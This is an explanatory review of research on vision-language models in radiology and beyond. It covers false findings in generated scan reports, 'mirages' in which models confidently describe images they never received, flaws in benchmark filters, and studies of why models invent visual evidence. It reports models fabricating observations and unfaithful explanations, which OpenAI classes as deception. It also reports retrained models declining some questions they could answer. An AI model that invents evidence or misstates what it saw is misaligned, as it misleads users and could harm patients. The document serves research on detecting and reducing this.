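Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to score 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. These are some of the results. "False claims" are clinically significant statements that the radiologist's report contradicts or doesn't support, so they include misreadings.

| Model | Scans | False claims per report | Significant findings reported correctly (%) |
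|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B | Chest X-ray | 0.63 | 49 |
| MAIRA-2 | Chest X-ray | 0.63 | 42 |
| MedGemma 27B | Chest X-ray | 1.22 | 27 |
| NV-Reason-CT | Chest CT | 0.38 | 38 |
| nnFoundationViT | Abdominal CT | 1.31 | 25 |
| Merlin | Abdominal CT | 1.52 | 8 |
| M3D-LaMed | Abdominal CT | 3.24 | 1 |

As with the ungrounded steps in reasoning chains, these averages don't give the share of reports affected.

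For comparison, the researchers also scored the same report of a normal scan for every patient. It misses nearly every disease but contains few false claims. In 38 of 41 tests, CT models made significantly more errors than this report did.

Some of the false claims clearly did not come from the scan. Merlin reported a removed uterus in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those where the radiologist's report described a prostate. CT-CHAT, a chest CT model, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and 49% of the others, so its reports of atelectasis are almost no help in telling which patients have it.

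Reader studies, in which radiologists grade the reports, are rarer. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, collected chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients who had a CT scan the same day. Three radiologists rated reports from five models and the original radiologists' reports without knowing the source of each. Separately, the researchers used software to extract the findings from each report and compared them with the CT scan.

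| Source of the report | Acceptable with at most minor changes (%) | "Hallucination" (%) | Lung opacity reported when CT showed none (%) | Pleural effusion reported when CT showed none (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 74.3 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 2.5 |
| AIRead | 84.5 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 8.0 |
| MedGemma | 71.4 | 5.4 | 52.5 | 25.0 |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 8.7 |
| MedVersa | 63.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
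| Lingshu | 41.1 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 9.8 |

"Hallucination" here covers only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison, a side view or the patient's history. One of MedVersa's reports, for example, included an invented statement about communication with a physician. A false lung opacity doesn't count. AIRead's hallucination rate was therefore only 0.3%, even though it reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, about twice as many as the radiologists did.

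The raters still preferred AIRead's reports to the radiologists', probably in part because AIRead detected more of the real opacities (78%, compared with 61% for the radiologists). The radiologists' reports also had a median length of only five words, and a national doctors' strike had increased some radiologists' workload. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead.

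Other reader studies give mixed results. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers found false positives in 11.3% of AI reports and 9.7% of radiologists' reports. AI did worse on liver MRI in *MRI2Rep* (2026). One radiologist accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals, and another accepted 70% and 100%. One AI report described two lesions correctly and invented a third, of a type that usually means cancer.

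### False findings in reports with a correct impression

No study appears to have reported how often radiology reports with a correct impression contain false findings. Jin and colleagues made a similar count for quiz questions, but the studies of reports count errors across all reports. Many of them also examine only the findings or only the impression. Corbière and colleagues, for instance, used only the findings section of the radiologists' reports as their reference.

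*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* comes closest to measuring how many correct impressions come with a false finding. It examines whether reports from a model called RadVLM have more accurate findings when their impressions are closer in meaning to the radiologist's, but a correlation of this kind can't give that number.

von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, collected the right data for short diagnoses, though not for full reports. They showed 180 scans, one image from each, to seven models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models gave the right diagnosis 17.3% of the time, and radiologists found at least one fabricated finding in 74.4% of the responses. The paper doesn't say how often the two occurred together. Since 25.6% of responses had no fabrication, all of the correct ones could be among them.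 It is equally possible that every correct response contained a fabrication. The researchers could settle the question by sorting the responses they already have.

Lim and colleagues' figures give a minimum for how often reports rated acceptable contained a false finding. AIRead reported an enlarged heart in 89 of the 478 patients (18.6%) when CT showed a heart of normal size. Its reports were acceptable in 84.5% of ratings. By the same calculation as for ClinHallu, at least 3.7% of the favourable ratings went to reports with this false finding. The true share could be much higher, and counting other false findings would raise it. But an acceptable report is not quite the same as one with a correct impression, and the software may have misread some reports. The heart can also look larger on an X-ray than on CT, so some of these claims may describe the X-ray fairly even though they are false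 of the patient.

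## Describing images that were never supplied

A radiology model that compares a scan with an earlier one it never received has invented part of its input. Models can also describe an image when they have received none at all. Ordinary users can encounter this because uploads fail, people forget attachments, and software that passes files between programs can drop an image without an error message. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied the problem in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which now have successors.

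They define a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing doubt or presenting the image as hypothetical. They reserve the word "hallucination" for false details added to a real input. Every visual observation in a mirage is invented and unfaithful, as is a comparison with a missing scan, but the observation may be true of the picture the user meant to send. If someone asks about a downy woodpecker and forgets to attach the photograph, a model that mentions a red spot on the head will often be right about the bird.

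### Phantom-0: 200 questions with no image

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers sent the models only the text. Averaged over the categories, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing the textbook features of that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro also identified a bird as a red-shouldered hawk, citing the rusty-red bars across its chest. Red-shouldered hawks do have such bars, so the species name was enough to suggest the evidence, as it was for the 2016 bird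 system.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The models did this less often in their chat apps than through developer interfaces, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. However, adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question produced similarly high rates in the apps.

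A judge model, GPT-5, classified each answer as a mirage or not. It saw only the answer and checked whether the answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage, whether or not it described anything. A bare "Spanish" in reply to a question about the language of a newspaper counted, while an answer that invented a whole scene but added "I can't be certain" would not. The rate is therefore a good measure of how often models fail to point out that an image is missing, but a rougher measure of how often they invent one.

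### Diagnoses from missing scans

In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart trace, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, without supplying any of the images. They asked about each one 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

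Asadi and colleagues conclude that mirages are biased towards disease. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". People who ask for a diagnosis of a mole usually have some reason to worry about it, so a model that had learned this would lean towards disease. The test also covered only one model. In one of the paper's examples from Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and found nothing wrong, which could be the more dangerous mistake for a patient who has pneumonia.

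### The mirage score

The questions in Phantom-0 have no right answers, so they can't show how often a model is right without an image. For that, Asadi and colleagues used six established benchmarks, three medical and three general. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) with the images and again without them, using the same prompts both times. The mirage score is the ratio of the two results:

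Mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%. The models' scores averaged 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

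These scores are high partly because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 70% right with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%, even though it learned nothing from the text. MicroVQA's questions have options from A to E, so guessing should be right about 20% of the time. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its mirage score to 57%, which is still substantial but much lower than the uncorrected score.

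Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. Other figures in their paper seem to contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32.1% of MicroVQA's questions without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. The same is true of the model on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions.

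A model may use an image to answer a question that it could have answered without one, just as most people could name the colour of a banana without a photograph but might well look at the photograph if they had it. The score therefore does not measure the share of answers that come from text, although people can also easily mistake it for that. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* makes this mistake when it reports that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance.

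### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then tested how well a model could do with text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with all the images removed. On test questions it hadn't been trained on, this "super-guesser" did better than every leading VLM they compared it with, and more than 10% better than radiologists on average.

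The super-guesser can't read an X-ray, so the result reflects a weakness in the benchmark. The super-guesser was trained on questions from the same source as the test questions, which let it learn patterns in how the questions and their wrong options are written. The radiologists were trying to read the X-rays and had no reason to study those patterns. The advantage would disappear with a real patient, because a real patient's scan doesn't come with four written options.

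The super-guesser also wrote explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. It invented all the visual evidence in its explanations, even when its answers were correct. A correct answer with a fluent visual explanation therefore doesn't show that a model used an image, or even received one.

A correct answer on MicroVQA is only weak evidence that the model received the image. GPT-5.1 is right 61.5% of the time with an image and 43.8% without. If a user thinks it equally likely that the image did or didn't reach the model, a correct answer raises the probability that it did from 50% to only 58%. A detailed description won't raise it any further if the model describes missing images as convincingly as real ones.

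### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this on GPT-5.1 with their own method, which leaves out the image without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason.

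GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when prompted to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is surprising because the model had the same useful information in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from obvious clues, while a model that proceeds as if it had the image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark.

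Memory of the benchmarks may partly explain this. Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about that benchmark in training. The comparison between guessing and mirages used only GPT-5.1 and one wording of the instruction. The request for a written reason could also have affected the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence for two separate ways of reasoning.

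Testing a model by telling it to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image. MicroVQA's developers had used a similar method to remove questions with clues in their wording, but GPT-5.1 could still answer 43.8% of the remaining questions without images.

### How the B-Clean filter works

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean. It has three required steps:

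1. Test every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

Applied with three models, the method cut the MicroVQA benchmark from 1,042 questions to 240, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images (%) | Correct with images (%) | Correct with images after B-Clean (%) |
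|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
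| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The way the filter selects questions makes GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA much harder to interpret, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the model could hardly use the images.

### Lucky guesses and harder questions

B-Clean removes a question if any of the three models answers it correctly without the image, even by luck. Suppose every question had five options and required the image, so that the models could only guess without it. Each model would miss a given question 80% of the time, and all three would miss it 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The filter would then remove about half of a valid benchmark. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, so luck can't explain all the removals, but many of the removed questions may well have needed the image.

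The overlap between the models supports this. If each model's correct answers without images had been unrelated to the others', about 219 of MicroVQA's questions would have survived the filter, close to the actual 240. A large group of questions that anyone could answer from the text would have produced much more overlap. Perhaps the wording often let a model rule out some of the options and guess among the rest. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where 514 and 428 questions survived instead of the expected 354 and 251.

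If filtering removed only lucky guesses, the benchmark would become smaller but not harder, because the remaining questions would be a random sample. Two other reasons suggest that accuracy would fall after filtering. One is that filtering is more likely to remove easy questions. A question with an obvious clue in its text may also be about a common disease or a clear picture, so the remaining questions may be harder even for someone who studies every image. Testing human experts on both versions would show how much harder they are.

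The other reason is that the filter keeps only questions that each model has already got wrong once. If a model can't interpret an image, it may fall back on the answer it gave without one, which is always wrong on these questions. A model that ignored every image and repeated its earlier answers would score 0% after filtering, while one that picked options at random would score about 20%. This selection probably explains why GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is below the rate for random guessing. The score doesn't mean that the model does worse with images than without them.

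The filter also discards questions on which the images probably helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so at least 185 of its answers went from wrong to right when it had the image. The filter kept only 37 of those questions and removed the other 148 or more because a different model had answered them correctly without the image. Some of the 185 changes may be due to chance, since a model's answers vary between runs.

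Asadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures and recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering. They also report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but each change was a swap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were within about two points of each other after filtering. With roughly 500 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

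### Whether models use the images they receive

Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images", but some readers drew a much broader conclusion from their study. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus called the study "damning" and linked it to earlier papers by Anh Totti Nguyen, one of which describes VLMs as blind.

Their own results show that models do use images. With images, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 68.2% of the MMMU-Pro questions that remained after filtering, all of which it had got wrong without images. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

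*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer without the image, although this figure includes lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 points in another. The larger gain shows that the models used the images in that domain, but a benchmark where images add almost nothing can't show whether a model looked at them.

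Even so, such averages don't show whether a model used the image for a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell this from the output alone, and looks for signs of it in the model's internal activity instead.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI published a simpler test seven months before the Stanford study. The company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often models answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, the model from the photo-location tests, gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

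OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to training that rewards confident answers. For GPT-5, it removed important content from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The low rate shows that this training worked on a very similar test, but the effect may not extend to all missing images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5 was among the models that often described images they had not received. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Asadi and colleagues asked about many more subjects than charts and tested versions of the model with and without extended reasoning.

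The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, separates prompts with strict rules about the answer's form from more lenient prompts.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Answered without the chart, strict prompts (%) | Answered without the chart, lenient prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

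According to OpenAI, instructions such as "Only output an integer" left no room to mention that the image was missing, and GPT-5.2 followed them more strictly than earlier models. This explains why the model's rate was so much higher on strict prompts than on lenient ones, but not why the rate on lenient prompts also rose by 20 points.

The same conflict affects the mirage scores. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, they kept the instruction that models "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that chose an option was following the prompt. An answer that is only a letter or integer also contains no invented observation, so neither the mirage scores nor the 88.8% measures how often models invented evidence.

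OpenAI classes all of these answers as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. This is close to what "unfaithful" means. A claim to have read a value from a missing chart fits the definition, but it is less clear that an answer that gives only a number does.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether further training could prevent mirages in ten open models. Ordinary training data rarely include questions with missing or wrong images, so they do little to teach models to decline. The researchers therefore paired each training question with four images: the right one, a black square, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. They trained the models to answer only when given the right image. Each model has a part that links images to text, and an earlier training stage taught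 this part to match questions with the right images.

A judge model then compared each response with a caption of the image the tested model had received. When a model was asked about a fracture but received a photograph of a dog, its response did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the mismatch or described the dog. This is a better check than the one for Phantom-0, in which the judge looked only for signs of doubt or an admission that the image was missing.

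On 1,000 new questions, the original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black or wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The trained models produced no mirages for black squares, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images from the same domain. These are the hardest to detect, since a chest X-ray of the wrong patient looks much like one of the right patient. Two human annotators also found responses to such images harder to judge, disagreeing about 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black squares.

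Training also made the models decline some questions they should have answered. The researchers trained one model four times with different random seeds, and the four versions declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions that came with the right image.

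## Why correct answers come with invented evidence

Teaching a model to decline questions about missing images doesn't explain why a model with a clear image would still invent part of it. One clue is that the invented detail in the earlier cases is usually something that tends to accompany the answer.

| Invented detail | What the system received | What the case suggests about the cause |
|---|---|---|
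| A red spot on a downy woodpecker | The species name, but no photograph | The answer alone can suggest the evidence |
| A comparison with an earlier scan | One X-ray, after training on reports that often compared two | A model can copy a habit from its training text |
| A lens-shaped bleed in the head | An exam question and a blank image | A model needs no scan to describe typical signs |
| Cyrillic lettering on a bus stop in Ukraine | A photograph of the bus stop | Unclear |

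The bird system, the report writer and the model with the blank scan had no way to check the details they gave. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error is harder to explain because it could have checked the bus stop.

Researchers have suggested four reasons why models invent evidence for correct answers, all of which could contribute to the same explanation. A model may settle on an answer early and then write a description that fits it. It may describe what usually accompanies the answer instead of what is in the image. It may rely less on the image as its text gets longer. Its training may also have rewarded correct answers whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

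### Settling on an answer early

If a model has already settled on an answer, stopping its reasoning early should not change that answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 open VLMs on science and mathematics questions with pictures. They cut each reasoning chain after every step, prompted the model for an answer and recorded the probability of each option. Models often favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. Later steps mostly reinforced that answer, even when it was wrong.

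The researchers also calculated how much the reasoning corrected:

Net gain = (wrong first answers that reasoning corrects ÷ all wrong first answers) − (right first answers that reasoning overturns ÷ all right first answers)

Suppose a model's first answers are wrong on 40 questions and right on 60. If reasoning corrects 20 of the wrong answers and overturns 6 of the right ones, the net gain is the share corrected minus the share overturned, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On mathematics questions, models trained specially in reasoning had larger gains than ordinary models and became steadily more accurate as they wrote more, so at least some of their reasoning improved their answers.

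Even so, much of what reasoning models write may come too late to affect their answers. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of a model's final answer typically stops changing before the model finishes writing, often after shifting in a single step. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

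The point at which a model settles on its answer depends on the question. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, gave four VLMs simple visual tasks, such as naming the colour of a marked shape or judging which side of a picture had more dots. Without reasoning, the models averaged 87% to 91%, compared with 31% for guessing. Another question combined these skills by asking which side of a scene of partly hidden shapes had more red circles. Average accuracy was 75.5% with reasoning but 58.6% without reasoning, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Recognising a bird or a country is probably more like the simple tasks, so rationalisation explains those cases better than it explains charts that require several steps.

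A model that settles on an answer early can rationalise it, but the text that follows isn't necessarily false. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide more direct evidence from five small text-only language models. A simple classifier could usually predict a model's final answer from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The classifier did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most.

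Cox and colleagues then altered this activity to push the models towards the opposite answer. Many answers changed, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new ones. One model was asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible. It originally answered correctly from a true premise, but after the change it claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

We would expect this if settling on an answer can lead a model to produce false evidence, but with two reservations. The researchers altered the activity throughout the reasoning, so they may have changed the stated facts directly as well as through the answer. The new answers were also wrong, so true facts could rarely have supported them, whereas a model with a correct answer usually has true evidence available and less need to invent any.

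### SPD-Faith Bench's internal analysis

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests VLMs for rationalisation with 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in small ways, such as a changed colour or a missing object. The best open model, GLM-4.5V, detected a difference 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3 out of 100 for how well its reasoning matched the real differences.

The researchers compared maps of a model's attention with what it wrote. Sometimes the model paid almost no attention to the part of the picture that had changed. At other times it attended to the right part but described it wrongly, which they interpret as rationalisation overriding what the model saw. But the model may instead have misread that part. An attention map shows which region contributed to the text, not whether the model identified the colour there correctly.

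The researchers also asked about each pair twice, once whether the photographs were the same and once whether they were different. When a model contradicted itself, its internal states for the two questions diverged sharply in the later layers. They diverged in the feed-forward parts of the network, which the researchers associate with knowledge stored in training, and not in the attention parts, which carry information from the image to the text. This suggests that stored expectations can override visual information. However, the analysis compares contradictory answers with consistent ones, not invented explanations with true ones, so it doesn't show that the answer came before the explanation.

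### When the reasoning changes the answer

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether changing a model's reasoning affects its answer. They used two small medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about radiology images. A language model changed one clinical detail in the VLM's reasoning, for example from a finding being present to being absent, and worked out which answer the edited reasoning implied. The researchers then made the VLM continue from the edited text as if the text were its own.

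| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the edited detail (%) | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| Answers that changed after a harmless paraphrase (%) | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Answers that followed an edit to whether a finding was present (%) | 86.0 | 74.3 |
| Answers that followed an edit from left to right or the reverse (%) | 17.2 | 47.4 |

(These figures cover questions with short, fixed answers for which the edit implied a different answer.)

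The low rates for paraphrases show that the answers depended on the clinical content, not just the wording. This is good evidence that a VLM's reasoning sometimes matters. If the models had invented a finding themselves, that finding might well have determined their answer, in which case the explanation would have been faithful even though it was false.

But a model can follow its reasoning even when it would be about as accurate without it. In one of Cox and colleagues' tasks, the language models were about as accurate without reasoning as with it, yet most of their answers changed when the researchers replaced their reasoning with a version that contained a mistake. The medical models' reasoning was also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. A sentence like "the heart appears enlarged" nearly answers a question about an enlarged heart, so a model that just repeated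 it would count as using its reasoning. Bhowal and colleagues didn't check whether the original reasoning accurately described the scans.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) also found that when models described photographs, those that invented more objects in their reasoning invented more in their final descriptions, with a correlation above 0.96. The models probably copied the objects from their reasoning, since they gave less than 4% of their attention to the image while writing the final description and most of the rest to their reasoning. An invented object in a long description is therefore more likely to be an early error that the model repeats than a justification for a conclusion it has already reached.

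### Reporting what usually accompanies the answer

Unlike rationalisation, language priors explain why a model would choose one invented detail over another, because they make a model more likely to mention details that text usually pairs with the answer. Researchers have edited pictures to contradict these priors and asked the same questions again, to test whether the priors can override what the picture shows.

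Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *VFaith*, used an image generator to alter more than 600 pictures so that a different option became correct. One edit replaced the statue of Christ the Redeemer above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty and left the city and bay unchanged. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by between one and 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89.0% to 82.8%. The researchers then examined the questions that each model had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly afterwards:

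Repeat ratio = (answers that stayed the same after the edit) ÷ (answers that were right before the edit and wrong after it)

The ratios ranged from 69% to 88%. With four options, a random wrong answer would match the old one about a third of the time, so the models were not picking wrong answers at random.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on memory or habits from training. But the ratio covers only the failures, and Gemini still answered more than four in five of the edited questions correctly. A model that missed the edit could also have inferred the old answer from the rest of the picture. The bay in Rio, for example, is good evidence for Christ the Redeemer. The models seem to have missed edits often. On 91 separate questions about how the altered details looked, Gemini scored 41.8% and no model scored much above 50%.

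*Seeing without Looking* tests the role of the surrounding scene more directly. The researchers asked seven open VLMs whether an object was present in photographs that contained it, then hid the object or replaced it with something unrelated.

| Photograph | Models' rate of answering "yes" (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 93–99 |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 67–94 |
| Black box over the object and its immediate surroundings | 44–84 |
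| Object replaced with something else (six models) | 27–63 |

A blacked-out object still has its outline, so someone might reasonably recognise a baseball glove from the black shape. Replacing the object is a better test, and even then the models reported the missing object at least a quarter of the time. Without any image, their accuracy was close to chance, so the question alone wasn't enough to produce correct answers. The rest of the photograph led the models to report the object.

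This could explain the Ukrainian bus stop. If Gemini identified the country from the road and landscape, it would have predicted that any writing on a bus stop would be in Cyrillic.

Yu and colleagues and *Seeing without Looking* tested answers rather than explanations. *Trick-or-Treat* gives better evidence about descriptions, because adding a suggestive X-ray made two of its three models report significantly more false signs of disease in an unchanged photograph. This experiment shows that an expectation can cause a false description, although the expectation came from a second image and many of the errors were misreadings.

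Expectations can't fully explain invented evidence, because they usually produce true details. A model that predicts Cyrillic lettering in a photo from Ukraine will usually be right, and its explanation will then match the image whether or not it read the sign. Some other factor must determine when a model reports an expected detail that the image doesn't show.

### Attention and the length of the text

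Researchers often propose that models attend less to the image as they write more. Attention consists of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that when researchers made a model reason for longer, it gave less weight to the image and more to the words of the prompt. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that reasoning models attend less to images than the models they were built from, and *Remember-R1* (2026) shows that attention to the image declined over successive reasoning steps on two benchmarks. In one of its examples, a model invented a blue sphere, included it in a count and gave the wrong total.

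Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable as the text grows, because the attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and a model spreads its attention evenly across all image and text tokens. The image receives 91% of the attention after 100 tokens of text, but only 50% after 1,000. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the model is neglecting the image.

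The link between low attention and invention is also hard to interpret. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image were hallucinated much more often than the rest. Low attention may have caused those errors, but it could equally have resulted from them, because when a model mentions a sphere that isn't there, no part of the image corresponds to the word. Longer explanations also contain more claims, which raises the chance of at least one false claim even if attention has no effect.

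Changing the attention is a better test, and it has had mixed results. *SPD-Faith Bench* increased the weight on the image, reduced the influence of the feed-forward layers and favoured words that depended on the relevant part of the picture. For one older model, the share of captions that named an absent object fell from 51.0% to 42.3%. Because the study made all three changes together, the improvement may not be due to attention. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), increasing attention to the image steadily improved answers about whether objects were present. For questions about how objects were related, a small increase helped but a larger one didn't. False descriptions of relations tended to occur when attention stayed on the same regions, so the location of a model's attention may matter as much as the amount.

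Other evidence suggests that attention patterns are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested three small VLMs on about 3,000 questions and found almost no correlation (0.001) between accuracy and the number of clusters in the model's attention to the image. Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 points in one model and 11 in another, so the models did use those regions. The study didn't measure the total amount of attention to the image, so it doesn't rule out that declining attention affects explanations.

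Parcalabescu and Frank found that images contribute more to explanations than to answers, which is harder to reconcile with the proposal. If models stopped using the image as they wrote, or wrote their explanations purely to fit the answer, we might expect the opposite. However, a large contribution from the image doesn't make an explanation accurate. A blurred shape that a model mistakes for lettering contributes to the text, and a description can depend heavily on the image but still include an invented object. The models in that study also predate those specially trained in long reasoning.

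Stopping early can help. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when a model was ready to answer, which cut average reasoning length by about three-quarters on two benchmarks and raised accuracy by about three points. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes questions that a model would have answered correctly if stopped early, but got wrong after it reasoned further and misread a chart or hallucinated. These results show that extra text can do harm, but not that declining attention is the reason. A model can also invent evidence without long reasoning, since the woodpecker's red spot appeared in a single sentence.

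### Rewards for answers and training on explanations

Models might describe images more accurately if training rewarded them for it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, using VLMs that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. They first examined two existing models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whose training had rewarded answering correctly and using zoomed-in crops, but not choosing useful crops. They replaced the crops with ones from the wrong part of the image and, in a separate test, inserted mistakes into the written reasoning.

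They then trained a third model with a different reward:

Reward = accuracy + format + α × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if a judge model can answer the question from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. Minimality is higher when the crops are small, and α sets the weight of these two terms.

| Model | Fall in accuracy with mistakes in the text (points) | Fall in accuracy with wrong crops (points) | Crops sufficient to answer (%) |
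|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 13.09 | 1.05 | 59.41 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 8.20 | 1.64 | 40.98 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 17.80 | 3.66 | 75.92 |

(All results are from V* Bench, a test of finding small details in large images.)

The new reward produced better visual evidence. The researchers also trained the same starting model with different rewards for comparison. A bonus for using crops, whatever they showed, sharply reduced the share of crops that were sufficient. Without the minimality term, the model learned to select very large crops, sometimes the whole image, which satisfied the judge but did not show a reader where to look.

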